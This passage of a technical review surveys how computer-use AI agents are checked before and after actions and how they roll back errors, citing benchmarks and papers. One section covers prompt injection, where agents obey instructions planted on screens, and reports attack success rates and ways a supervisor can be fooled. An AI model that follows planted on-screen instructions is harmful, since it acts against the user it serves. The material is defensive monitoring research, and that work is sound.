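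One experiment, however, weakens their case against invented mistakes. Wu and colleagues trained two critics on the same 50,000 correct actions. The first was also trained on 50,000 mistakes generated by rules, and the second on 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. The first scored 60.0% on OS-Critic Bench, while the second scored 55.4%, below the untrained model's 58.3%. Real mistakes evidently help little if their labels are unreliable. GAIA avoids GPT-4o's errors by comparing actions with a recording, but this method can mark correct actions as wrong. For example, clicking a Back icon counts as wrong if the recording used the system's Back command, although both do the same thing.

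### Checking where a click will land

All these critics can approve an action because its description sounds right. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the actor describes its action as a click on the Sales menu, but the coordinates point to the Catalog icon next to it. GUI-Critic-R1 accepts the click. Lee and colleagues' system, HiViG, draws a cross on the screenshot at the proposed coordinates to show the critic which element is there. During training, they also hid the actor's description in 30% of the examples to stop the critic from relying on it. HiViG uses only screenshots, not the accessibility tree.

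After each step, HiViG's critic also updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved and what has failed, which the actor reads before choosing its next action. Lee and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 3 Flash as the actor, a stronger model than the actors in the OS-Oracle experiments. HiViG raised its success rate from 30.5% to 45.5% on web tasks, from 58.0% to 61.6% on phones and from 35.8% to 44.2% on Windows Agent Arena, each in a single run. GUI-Critic-R1 lowered the same actor's average success rate from 41.4% to 36.1%.

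Much of HiViG's gain on the web came from the summary. The summary alone raised Gemini 3 Flash to 42.9%, while the check of proposed actions alone raised it to 35.1%. An actor that has a summary of its past attempts proposes fewer actions that a critic would need to reject. With the open model Qwen3-VL-32B as the actor, however, the full system increased the average time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

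### Choosing among several proposals

The actor can also propose several actions at once and leave the choice to the critic. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives the general rule. If the actor proposes $a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N$ and the critic gives each a score, the software executes

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t^i} C(g, h_t, s_t, a_t^i)$$

In *GTA1* (2025), a judge compares the proposed actions and picks one, and the judge can be the same model that proposed them. GAIA uses eight proposals and executes the one with the highest confidence among those its critic labels correct. If the critic rejects all eight, GAIA executes the first one.

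With this method, GAIA's second critic raised UI-TARS 1.5 from 55.8% to 65.6% on the phone dataset AndroidControl, and from 32.9% to 50.2% on GUI-Odyssey. These figures are percentages of correct individual steps on recorded screens, not of completed tasks. The gains were generally smaller for actors whose mistakes were not in the critic's training data. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 13.2% to 18.8% on AndroidControl and from 11.4% to 14.5% on GUI-Odyssey. Going from one proposal to eight increased the time per step from 1.5 to 3.3 seconds. At eight proposals, Wang and colleagues measured 2.0 seconds for the critic and 1.3 for the actor, although they attribute most of the time to the actor.

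Choosing among proposals fails when all of them are wrong. The actor can't learn from a score what to do differently, but it might from a written objection. Wu and colleagues chose to judge each action separately because a critic that only compares two actions must prefer one even if both are useless. When Lee and colleagues had general-purpose models score two proposals per step, Gemini 3 Flash's average stayed at about 41%. However, two proposals offer little choice, and the scorers hadn't been trained for the task.

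*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic chooses better when it knows what each action would do. At each step, the actor proposed three actions. The software saved the state of the virtual machine, then tried each action, took a screenshot of the result and reset the machine. The critic saw these screenshots before choosing an action.

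Showing the judge the real screens that would follow each proposed action hardly helped. Nguyen and colleagues gave the models a tutorial for each of 360 OSWorld tasks and allowed 50 steps. The newest actor model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 68.2% of tasks when it proposed one action per step and 71.0% when a judge chose among three. It completed 70.7% when the judge also saw the next screen and 72.3% with three steps of look-ahead, a gain within the noise. Without tutorials, an older model gained about three points from two steps of look-ahead but nothing from one.

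To find out why, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 2,116 failed attempts by cause. Most often, the actor and judge misjudged whether the task was complete and stopped too early. The next most common problem was that the judge couldn't tell which outcome was progress, and it often chose the same failed action again. All the models came from one family, and none had special training as a judge. Still, the results make it doubtful that a pre-execution critic's main weakness is having to guess the result. A comparison with human experts in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) also suggests this. In a sample of 200 steps, a critic that saw only the current screen agreed with the experts 88.7% of the time, and one that also saw the next screen agreed 90.6% of the time. However, the first critic judged whether the action was a reasonable plan, while the second judged whether it had worked.

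### Actions that don't serve the user

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies a more lenient standard than correctness. It defines an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not some other directive, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and could reasonably contribute to the task. The action doesn't have to be efficient or even succeed, so opening the wrong menu while looking for the export function would be aligned. GUI-Critic-R1, by contrast, may flag a working route through the settings because a shortcut exists.

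Under the first condition, text on the screen does not count as an instruction from the user. A web page, document or pop-up may contain sentences addressed to an agent, and some people plant them deliberately. If a note in the spreadsheet said to send the file to another address, the actor should treat the note as part of the sheet's contents. If the actor obeys it, the supervisor should stop the action, even if it looks like a sensible response to the note.

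To measure how well supervisors apply this standard, Ning and colleagues built MisActBench, which contains 2,264 actions from 558 trajectories. Three people labeled each action, and 1,000 were misaligned. In 562 of these, the agent followed planted instructions, while 210 were harmful mistakes and 228 were irrelevant to the task. Serious mistakes rarely occur naturally in harmless trajectories, so the team inserted some of them, such as an unrequested deletion.

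Their supervisor, DeAction, checks each proposed action in up to two stages. A quick check approves actions that are obviously necessary, such as opening the email program to send an email, and gives a one-sentence reason. Anything else goes to a fuller analysis in four parts:

1. Look for instructions on the screen that could mislead the agent.
2. Work out what the proposed click or keystroke means in this context.
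3. Predict its consequences.
4. Judge whether it serves the user's goal.

DeAction sends its objections back to the actor, which revises the action. In the live tests, it allowed up to three rounds of correction. It represents the history with one short description of each past step instead of old screenshots, which was faster and more accurate.

Using GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction flagged 76.8% of the misaligned actions in MisActBench, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. Two earlier methods, Task Shield and InferAct, found slightly fewer misaligned actions, and only 61.3% and 56.0% of their flags were correct. Actions that followed planted instructions were the easiest to detect and make up more than half of the misaligned actions, so the overall figure overstates how well DeAction finds an agent's own mistakes.

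On a subset of the benchmark, the quick check alone took 4.2 seconds per action and caught 86.7% of the misaligned actions, but only 70.6% of its flags were right. Adding the fuller analysis reduced false alarms, raising the share of correct flags to 85.4%, but the share of misaligned actions caught fell to 75.1% and the time rose to 11.3 seconds. In live use, the quick check approved 45% of actions by itself, and DeAction took up about a quarter of the time per step.

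Ning and colleagues ran three agents with and without DeAction, using the faster GPT-5.1 Instant as its model. RedTeamCUA contains tasks with planted instructions, while the OSWorld tasks have none:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI CUA | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
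| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

DeAction's protection against planted instructions is large and consistent. Its effect on ordinary tasks is small, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three agents on those tasks, lost about two points. Some of the remaining failures occurred because DeAction misread which element a pair of coordinates referred to, or took too narrow a view of what was relevant to the task. Well-disguised instructions could also deceive it, in both the quick check and the fuller analysis, because it reads the same screen as the actor.

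## Comparing the screen before and after an action

After an action, a supervisor can compare the new screen with the old one instead of predicting the result. The comparison can answer three questions, each requiring more resources than the last: whether anything changed, whether the change matched what the actor expected, and whether it brought the task closer to completion. Ordinary code can answer the first in milliseconds. The second needs a model and a statement of what the actor expected, and the third needs the user's instruction and usually the history as well.

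### Waiting for the screen to settle

If the software takes the second screenshot while a page is still loading, a correct click looks like a failed one. The simplest remedy is a fixed pause. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop system that records successful tasks to replay later. The system takes a screenshot, executes the action, waits briefly and takes another. But a fixed pause has to be long enough for the slowest page, so it wastes time on all the others.

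*LLM-Guided Scenario-based GUI Testing* (Yu, Ling and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGen, a system that tests phone apps by working through everyday tasks such as sending an email. ScenGen uses GPT-4V in several roles. As the Supervisor, the model first looks at the current screenshot and decides whether the app is still loading. If it is, ScenGen waits longer before judging the action. These loading checks use about 6,000 tokens per test (tokens are the small units in which providers measure text and images), slightly more than ScenGen uses to decide what to do.

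A loading check works best when the page shows that it is loading, for example with a spinner, but a spreadsheet program that is too busy to respond may look idle.

### BacktrackAgent's verifier and judger

In *BacktrackAgent*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a phone agent that checks every action after executing it, using one rule-based component and one trained model. Its actor, a version of the open model Qwen2-VL-7B, picks from a list of every action possible on the current page, and the software executes it.

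The rule-based component, the verifier, tests two things. The action must be a properly formatted click, scroll, text input or declaration that the task is complete. The page must also change, unless the action was such a declaration. Its verdict on the action $a_t$ is

$$v_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is valid and } (s_{t+1} \neq s_t \text{ or } a_t = \text{complete}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

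The judger is a second trained version of Qwen2-VL-7B. It answers yes or no to the question of whether the action helps to complete the task:

$$j_t = J(g, h_t, s_t, A(s_t), a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $h_t$ contains the earlier actions but not their screens, and $A(s_t)$ lists the actions that were possible on the old page. The main difference from a pre-execution critic is the last input, the page that resulted from the action. BacktrackAgent keeps the action only if $v_t = j_t = 1$. Otherwise it goes back to the old page, and its reflector component proposes a different action.

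In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to order one large black tea latte with extra vanilla syrup for home delivery. On the search page, the agent clicks a recommended matcha latte. Later it presses a plus sign, which raises the order to two cups, and then selects the extra-large size. All three actions are valid and change the page, so they pass the verifier. The judger rejects them because the resulting pages don't match the user's request.

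To train the judger, Wu and colleagues ran the actor on recorded tasks and compared its actions with the recorded ones. On Mobile3M, a collection of recordings from 49 phone apps, this produced 27,463 wrong actions to go with 259,725 correct ones. As with GAIA's training data, a valid action can be labeled wrong because it follows a different route from the recording. Mobile3M is unusual in that an automatic explorer tried every available action on each page and stored the result, so the judger could learn from what wrong actions actually did.

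### How much each check contributes

Wu and colleagues tested the agent on 2,689 Mobile3M tasks with different parts switched off:

| Version | Tasks completed | Tasks with every action as recorded |
|---|---|---|
| No checks or retries | 48.46% | 29.56% |
| Verifier only | 48.79% | 29.90% |
| Judger only | 53.66% | 32.99% |
| Verifier and judger | 54.11% | 33.51% |
| Verifier and judger, with a drawn mark in place of the result page | 49.16% | 28.93% |

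Checking and retrying raised the success rate by 5.65 points. Removing the judger from the full system lowers the rate by 5.32 points, while removing the verifier lowers it by only 0.45, or about 12 tasks. The verifier's effect is hardly more than the difference between training runs, since two retrained copies of the full system completed 53.70% and 53.85% of tasks.

According to the paper, the verifier contributes little because a trained actor rarely produces an invalid action. The judger also overlaps with the verifier, because it receives both pages and can detect when they are the same. Still, the verifier takes 0.003 seconds per step and the judger about 0.8, so there is little reason to leave the verifier out.

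Verification is easier with Mobile3M than on a live computer because the dataset marks equivalent pages, so code can reliably detect when nothing has changed. On a desktop, a clock or a blinking cursor constantly changes a few pixels, so a test for identical images would let a failed click pass. A developer can make the test ignore small differences, but it may then miss a newly ticked checkbox. ScenGen uses GPT-4V to decide whether the screen has really changed, and does not count battery displays, rotating banners or pop-up advertisements as real changes.

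The success rates in the table also use a lenient measure, which counts a task as completed if the agent reaches the final page of the recorded attempt. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets credit for searching for "Gold Price" when the user wanted today's gold price. On the stricter measure in the last column, which requires every action to match the recording, checking adds 3.95 points.

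### A drawn mark in place of the result page

For many recorded tasks, nobody knows what a wrong action would have led to. Wu and colleagues therefore tried giving the judger the old page, marked to show the agent's action, in place of the result page. For a click on the extra-large cup, the mark is a red box around that button, whereas the real result page shows the new size selected. With the marked page, the gain in completed tasks fell from 5.65 points to 0.70, and fewer tasks matched the recording than without any checks.

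The marked version is in effect a pre-execution check, because it uses only evidence available before the click. Most of the benefit on Mobile3M therefore came from looking at the actual result. This conflicts with the OSWorld experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which showing a judge the real next screen hardly helped. One possible reason is that their judges had no special training, while BacktrackAgent's judger was trained on more than 287,000 examples with result pages. The tasks also differ, since a phone app that opens the wrong product usually shows that product's name in large type, while a desktop program may give no such clue.

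Marks may be more useful on other data. On Auto-UI, a larger collection of recorded phone tasks for which only marks were available, the full system got every action right in 29.72% of tasks, compared with 25.83% for the actor alone. Some of that gain may come from additional training that rewarded the actor for actions the verifier and judger accepted. This training added 1.93 points to the success rate on Mobile3M.

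### Why typing became less accurate

BacktrackAgent did better than ReachAgent, an earlier agent from the same group, on every type of action except typing. It was 95.0% accurate in declaring tasks complete, compared with 91.8% for ReachAgent. But it chose the right text field in 91.2% of typing actions, down from 92.8%, and typed the right text in 86.8%, down from 88.8%.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons. Typing changes only a small part of the page, so the judger has little evidence to use. And when the agent tries again, it tends to replace the text with words from the task. Suppose the actor in the export task types the correct file name, "Q3", and the judger rejects it. The actor might then replace it with "sheet Q3", which is wrong.

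The drop is only about ten actions in the whole test, and the comparison is between two different agents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The problem is easier to avoid on a desktop, where code can often read the contents of a text field through UI Automation and compare them with what the actor meant to type.

### Stating the expected effect in advance

Checking whether an action had its intended effect is narrower than checking whether it helped with the task, and it requires the supervisor to know what the actor intended. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained an actor called VeriGUI to write the expected effect of each action, such as "A list of bus directions from Eastwood to Chatswood will appear." At the next step, the same model compares the new screen with this sentence before choosing another action. It outputs SUCCESS if they match and NO_CHANGE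 if they don't, even if the screen has changed in some other way.

UFO's actor also reviews its own last action, but VeriGUI has to predict the result first. This makes it harder to treat an unexpected screen as the intended one, but the check still isn't independent because the prediction rests on the same assumptions as the action.

In the first of VeriGUI's two training stages, the model learns from examples, 70% of which are ordinary successful steps and 30% failures. To make a failure, Zhang and colleagues pair the screen from before an action with a history in which the action has already happened. GPT-4o invents the failed action, which may be a near miss of the target, the wrong kind of action, an action on the wrong element, a wait when the model should act, or a click on an empty area. From these failures, the model learns to report that nothing changed, explain why, and take the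 correct action.

An unchanged screen is realistic after a click on an empty area, but a click on the wrong button usually opens something. The paper defends the simplification by citing another study, in which repeated ineffective actions caused 72.3% of the failures in 1,265 attempts. It also says its recovery test doesn't cover unintended pages, partly completed changes or crashes.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on the same material, with the reward

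$$R = R_{\text{action}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{effect}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{verification}}$$

The action term is 1 for the recorded action and −1 for any other. The effect term measures how closely the predicted effect resembles a reference text written by GPT-4o, and counts only if the action is correct. The verification term is 1 for a correct verdict, −0.5 for a false alarm and −2 for a missed error.

These unequal penalties determine how likely a failure must be before the model should report one. If the last action failed with probability $p$, the expected reward for answering SUCCESS is $(1-p) - 2p = 1 - 3p$. For NO_CHANGE it is $p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.5p - 0.5$. The second is higher whenever $p$ exceeds one third, so training favors reporting a failure even when success is somewhat more likely. This makes sense if a false alarm wastes only a little time, but one that leads the agent to repeat a payment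 or resend a message could do harm.

### How well VeriGUI recovers

Zhang and colleagues built a robustness benchmark from recorded phone tasks. Each case shows an unchanged screen and a history that includes a failed action. The benchmark measures how often a model repeats the failed action and how often it takes the correct one from the recording:

| Model | Repeats the failed action | Takes the recorded correct action |
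|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% |

VeriGUI starts from the two Qwen models and improved on them considerably at both sizes. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action least often but seldom took the recorded one. This may have more to do with trouble locating targets than with noticing failures, since GPT-5.1 also located the right target in only 30.0% of ordinary steps on these tasks. The test favors VeriGUI because its training included failures made in much the same way. The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because every case is a failure.

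Most of the improvement came from the failure examples. Training the 3B model only on successful steps lowered its recovery rate from 35.0% to 29.7%, presumably because it learned to treat every action as successful. Adding failed steps raised the rate to 45.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 51.1%. When reinforcement learning rewarded only correct actions, the rate was 44.9%, so the later gain came from the rewards for verification and prediction.

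VeriGUI-7B also did better than its starting model in live tests without inserted failures. It completed 25.1% of AndroidWorld tasks, up from 14.9%, and 59.7% of MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, up from 47.0%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned a general habit of checking its work. However, it had also received a lot of ordinary training on phone tasks, and the experiments that separate the effect of that training from the effect of learning to check cover only recorded tasks.

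A case in the VeriGUI paper shows why a failed check shouldn't automatically lead to a second click. The agent taps Compose in an email app, but the connection is slow and the inbox stays on the screen. Tapping again may create two drafts. VeriGUI reports NO_CHANGE, identifies the network as a possible cause, waits two seconds and then opens the compose screen. The verdict is the same for a slow app and a missed button, so the decision to wait depends on the model's written diagnosis.

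### Comparing screenshots with a specialized network

A general vision-language model has to work out for itself how two screenshots differ. Qian (2026), in *VisCritic*, builds the comparison into the model. The same image encoder processes both screenshots, divides each into patches and represents every patch by a vector. For patch $i$, the network subtracts the old vector from the new one and gives the patch a weight:

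$$\Delta F_i = F_{t+1,i} - F_{t,i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\lVert \Delta F_i \rVert / \beta)}{\sum_k \exp(\lVert \Delta F_k \rVert / \beta)}$$

Patches that changed more get more weight, and the learned parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the amount of change affects the weight. The network combines these differences with the action and the instruction. It estimates the probability that the action succeeded, scores the progress from −1 to 1, and classifies the type of error, such as no effect, wrong target or timeout. A probability of success below 0.5 counts as a failure.

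Qian trained VisCritic on about 202,000 examples from existing recordings, without new human labels. Steps from successful attempts served as correct actions. To create examples of wrong actions, the training software swapped in a different action or a result screen from another attempt. Other wrong examples came from pairs of nearly identical screenshots and from steps in failed attempts after they diverged from a successful route. Training on the nearly identical pairs helps the network recognize a click that did nothing, but it could also lead the network to mark correct actions as wrong when they barely change the screen.

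To test the value of learned comparison, Qian gave the same prediction network three kinds of evidence. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall in a single number:

| Evidence | Purely visual changes | Changes of content or page | No change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text describing the expected change | 58.3% | 74.1% | 62.7% | 66.2% |
| Differences between pixels | 71.6% | 63.8% | 78.4% | 70.5% |
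| Learned comparison | 84.3% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 84.6% |

Text comparison did badly on changes such as a highlighted button or a switched icon. Pixel differences were fairly good at detecting that nothing had happened but less useful when a new page opened, because most pixels change whether or not it is the right page. The learned comparison handled all three cases about equally well.

On AndroidWorld, VisCritic had 87.1% precision and 83.4% recall, compared with 75.6% and 64.3% for a reimplementation of BacktrackAgent. These figures measure how well a supervisor identifies successful actions, not the share of wrong actions it catches.

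VisCritic also helped agents complete more tasks in a comparison where all methods used the same retry procedure. The success rate of an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 22.8% to 29.4% on WebArena's web tasks and from 14.2% to 17.1% on OSWorld. GUI-Critic-R1, which checks actions in advance, did slightly better on OSWorld, with 17.4%. On AndroidWorld the agent's success rate rose from 24.6% to 29.8%, but that is a difference of only about two tasks out of 34, and Qian found that VisCritic's advantage over the best text-based method was not statistically significant.

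The check adds only 66 milliseconds per step because VisCritic doesn't generate any text. It has trouble with small changes in text, such as a counter going from 3 to 4, so it may miss a wrong folder in a save dialog if the name differs from the right one by a single word. It also has trouble with movement unrelated to the action, such as animations, advertisements and content that loads late.

### What to ask for in a supervisor's prompt

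A yes-or-no question forces the supervisor to treat a slow page as either a success or a failure. EchoPath's prompt for checking a step offers four outcomes instead:

- **Succeeded:** the expected result is visible in the new screenshot, or other evidence proves it.
- **Progressed:** the result isn't fully visible yet, but the screen has clearly moved toward the goal, for example because a save dialog has opened.
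- **Pending:** the operation still seems to be under way and nothing is obviously in its way.
- **Blocked:** the screen is unchanged, the wrong window or an error message prevents the next step, or there is direct evidence of failure.

The verifier also has to describe any obstacle so that the actor can take it into account. The four outcomes call for different responses. After "pending", the agent should wait and look again, and after "progressed", it should continue without undoing anything. Telling "pending" from "blocked" still takes judgment, since the screen may look the same in both cases.

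For the comparison, EchoPath's planning prompt requires the planner to state with every action what will be visible in the next screenshot if the action succeeds. "The Save As dialog is open" would meet this requirement, unlike "the export is going well."

The prompt also tells the verifier not to infer success from a program running, from the menu bar, or from an assumption about which field will receive the typing. When exact text matters, the verifier must look for missing or extra characters, outdated text and signs of unsaved changes. This makes it less likely to approve an edit just because the requested word appears somewhere. It may also use evidence from outside the screenshot, such as a record that a download is complete. Zhao and colleagues tested how well EchoPath replays recorded tasks, but didn't measure the verifier's accuracy separately.

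ScenGen's Supervisor makes a separate model call for each check. Once the app has stopped loading, it compares the pages before and after the action to decide whether the expected change took place. If not, it checks whether the action had any real effect, because ScenGen only needs to reverse actions that did. The Supervisor then uses the list of past actions and the last two screenshots to decide whether the test is complete. The loading, change and completion checks account for about two thirds of ScenGen's tokens, and the page comparison uses the most.

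The results suggest that this kind of supervisor is better at correcting clicks on the wrong control than bad decisions about what to do next. ScenGen found the right control in 258 of 312 cases at first and in 305 after corrections, which removed 47 of 54 errors. Of its 408 decisions about what to do next, 392 were right at first and 396 after corrections, which removed only 4 of 16 errors. Half of those 16 errors were about when to stop. Three of the paper's authors judged what counted as right. A click on the wrong control usually opens a page that looks wrong, but a bad decision can lead to the page that the actor expected.

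### The export task after each click

The four ways of failing to export sheet Q3 show how far each question reaches:

| Error | Did anything change? | Did the expected change occur? | Did it help with the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The click on File does nothing | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The actor picks Print instead of Save As | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The actor saves in Documents instead of Reports | Missed | Probably missed | Caught if the supervisor reads the folder in the old screenshot |
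| The actor exports Q2 instead of Q3 | Missed | Missed | Caught only if the supervisor notices the selected tab |

When a click on File has no visible effect, the supervisor should first return "pending", because the program may be busy. If the menu still hasn't opened after a short wait, the supervisor should return "blocked", and the actor can click again.

An actor that saves with the wrong folder or sheet selected has skipped a step, so there is no failed action to detect. Clicking Save closes the dialog, as expected. Even a supervisor that checks whether the click helped with the task may approve it, since the user wanted to save.

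A more specific prompt could help the supervisor catch errors. It could require the supervisor to name the selected sheet, folder, file type and file name, and compare each with the instruction, before accepting a click on Save. For most of these details, the supervisor would need the screenshot from before the click or metadata that the software read at that point, although some errors don't show up in either.

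Even if the supervisor catches the wrong folder at this point, the file is already in Documents. A correct second attempt would put another copy in Reports, but the first copy would stay in Documents unless the agent also deleted it.

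## Returning to an earlier state

If the actor exports a CSV from Excel to Documents instead of Reports, the open window switches to the new CSV file, so the next Save would write to that file and keep only one sheet. To return to the earlier state, the actor has to delete the CSV and reopen the original workbook. A supervisor that orders a rollback therefore has to decide how far back the actor should go, and the actor needs a way to get there.

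### How far back to go

The actor exports the wrong sheet because it opens the File menu without first selecting the Q3 tab. If the supervisor notices only after the file exists, going back one step returns the actor to the save dialog with the wrong sheet still selected.

In their experiments for *BEAP-Agent*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that when their agent recognized an error, the step just before was often not the cause, because many actions give no useful feedback until several steps later. They don't report how often this happened, but they conclude that an agent like BacktrackAgent, which goes back one page at a time, can't repair most such errors.

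*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 204 failed attempts at OSWorld tasks, 144 of them by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to find out where failures begin. Annotators worked backward from the final failure to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake, ignoring steps that only carried an older one forward. Two annotators picked exactly the same step in 85.8% of cases, although they were checking a diagnosis that software had proposed, which may have raised their agreement. Faulty reasoning or control, such as forgetting a constraint or misjudging progress, caused 110 of the 204 failures. Only 25 came from acting on the wrong element or operating it incorrectly.

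Models find these steps much less reliably than people do. The team's debugging agent picks out suspicious steps and looks at the screenshots before and after each one. On the Claude failures, it did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, finding the exact step in 29.2% of cases and a step within two of it in 47.9%. When Gemini read the whole record in a single pass, the figures were 20.8% and 38.2%. If a supervisor goes back too far, the agent has to repeat correct work, and if it doesn't go back far enough, the mistake stays in place.

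Yet a rough guess at the restart point may be good enough. Zhang and colleagues restarted the agent one step before the cause that annotators had marked, and gave it a diagnosis and notes on similar failures. It completed 43 of the 144 tasks. When their software chose the restart point and supplied a diagnosis without the notes, the agent completed 41. With only a record of its earlier attempt, it completed 20 from the marked step, compared with 18 when it carried on from the end of the failed attempt. The experiments differ in several ways, but knowing what had gone wrong seems to have helped more than going back.

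Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, also found that choosing the return point precisely matters less than expected. They took 83 OSWorld tasks that an agent called EvoCUA-32B had failed and let it resume from different points, with up to five attempts from each. Resuming from the step before the error worked better than restarting from the beginning, and so did resuming from a randomly chosen earlier step. Unlike a restart, a partial return keeps some of the correct work. The advantage was largest on the first attempts and shrank as the agent got more of them.

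### Going back with ordinary clicks and keys

The simplest way to go back is to use the application's own Undo command or Back button. Undo usually covers edits to one document. It doesn't delete an exported file, and pressing Ctrl+Z after the export could reverse the user's last edit to the sheet. A browser's Back button may lose the contents of a half-completed form, and it doesn't cancel an order the user has already submitted. The browser button also covers little desktop work, as Bang and colleagues classify only 12.7% of OSWorld tasks and 21.3% of Windows Agent Arena tasks as web tasks.

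If no such command exists, the agent can choose its own actions to reverse a step, such as closing a dialog, clearing a checkbox or deleting a file. BEAP-Agent uses such actions to backtrack in a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it leads before returning to the nearest point with an untried alternative.

In the formal version, $A(s)$ is the set of actions possible on screen $s$, and $T(s,a)$ is the screen that follows action $a$. The agent keeps a record $Z$ of the transitions it has already explored. The untried actions on a screen are

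$$U(s) = \{a \in A(s) \mid (s, a, T(s,a)) \notin Z\}$$

and the search follows the rule

$$\mathrm{DFS}(s) = \begin{cases} \text{finish} & \text{if the task is complete} \\ \mathrm{DFS}(T(s,a)) & \text{if some } a \in U(s) \text{ remains} \\ \text{backtrack} & \text{if } U(s) = \varnothing \end{cases}$$

Suppose the actor looks for the export function in the Data menu and ends up two dialogs deep without finding it. The search backs out of both dialogs to the spreadsheet window, where it has not yet tried the File menu, and records the Data menu as a failed route.

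On a real desktop, an agent can't literally exhaust $A(s)$, since it could click any pixel or type any text. BEAP-Agent therefore leaves the decision to models:

1. The Planner, which uses GPT-4o, breaks the task into subtasks.
2. The Executor, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, chooses and carries out an action.
3. The Tracker, also GPT-4o, updates the list of subtasks and returns CONTINUE, BACKTRACK, FAIL or DONE.
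4. After BACKTRACK, the Executor uses the history to work out actions that lead back. The Tracker then answers RECOVERED or NOT_RECOVERED, and the Executor tries again if the answer is negative.
5. After a recovery, the Planner writes a new plan that avoids the failed route and keeps the completed subtasks.

BEAP-Agent completed 28.2% of OSWorld tasks within 50 steps, compared with 26.3% without backtracking, or about seven more tasks out of 369. It backtracked in 35.8% of tasks, or about 132. Its attempts to return to a valid state succeeded 65.5% of the time and took 2.72 steps on average. After a successful return, the agent still had to find the right action, and the net gain of only about seven tasks means that a return seldom turned a failure into a success.

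Tracking progress helped BEAP-Agent somewhat more than backtracking did. The agent completed 23.6% of tasks with neither the Tracker nor the backtracking that depends on it. Adding the Tracker raised this by 2.7 percentage points, and adding backtracking raised it by another 1.9. Backtracking succeeded most often in Chrome, in more than 80% of attempts. Lu and colleagues attribute this to larger changes between pages, which give the Tracker more information.

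*PrecogUI* (2026) reports similar rates for an agent that first tries to navigate back to a stable screen. The agent needed recovery in 12.4% to 18.6% of its attempts at long tasks, and resumed successfully in about 70% to 73% of those. If navigation fails, the system restarts the task from its known starting state, which happened in 2.4% of attempts on the phone dataset GUI-Odyssey. A benchmark can always provide that starting state, but a user's computer can't always do so.

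### Checking that the rollback worked

BEAP-Agent's search treats a state as a page configuration, so two states that look the same count as one state. If the agent closes the save dialog and returns to the spreadsheet, the Tracker can output RECOVERED even though the stray file is still in Documents. The paper describes no other test of whether a return succeeded, so the 65.5% is presumably based on the Tracker's judgment of the screen.

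Bang and colleagues use a stricter test. They take a successful run and stop it before some action $a_k$, when the screen is $s_k$. A model then deliberately makes a mistake and has to return to that point. To see whether it has, software replays the remaining actions of the original run from the recovered state $\hat{x}$. The return counts as successful only if the benchmark's script $\Phi$ then accepts the task and the recovered screen $\hat{s}$ closely matches the old one:

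$$R = \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(\hat{x}; a_k, \dots, a_T) = 1\big] \;\wedge\; \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{SSIM}(\hat{s}, s_k) \geq 0.99\big]$$

SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two images are. The image comparison catches visible differences, and the replay can reveal hidden ones, such as a changed settings file. When only one of the two tests failed, human judges agreed in 81.2% of cases that the rollback had not worked, so each test finds faults that the other misses.

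Agents did poorly on this test even when they had only one mistaken step to reverse. Left to carry on with the task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed by restoring the earlier state in 27.0% of cases with two steps available, and in 6.4% with ten. The rate probably fell because an agent with more steps continues working and moves away from the earlier state. An agent also fails the test if it repairs the mistake by a different route, so a low score doesn't prove that it can't correct itself. Telling the models to return and showing them the target screen raised success by an average of 17.9 percentage points, but even the best models often failed.

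An inaccurate return can make matters worse. In complete OSWorld runs, adding a recovery procedure changed the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.3% to 71.8% and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8% to 41.6%. But the success rate of EvoCUA-32B, which almost never managed to return, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, and that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 17.3% to 15.7%. These differences are uncertain because there were only two runs per setting. One of the team's examples shows how the damage can arise. The agent was supposed to be back at an open font menu, but a terminal window covered it, and the agent scrolled as if the menu were in front.

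*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that uses a separate model call to verify success instead of accepting the actor's own report. The call reads fresh screenshots and checks that the requested values have changed and the protected ones have not. To roll back, TaskVM works out inverse actions from its record of what it has done. It restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents restored it in none of eight, but they had no restore command, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good TaskVM's method is. TaskVM also judges only what is on the screen, so its check would have to include opening Documents to catch the stray export.

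### Replaying from the start

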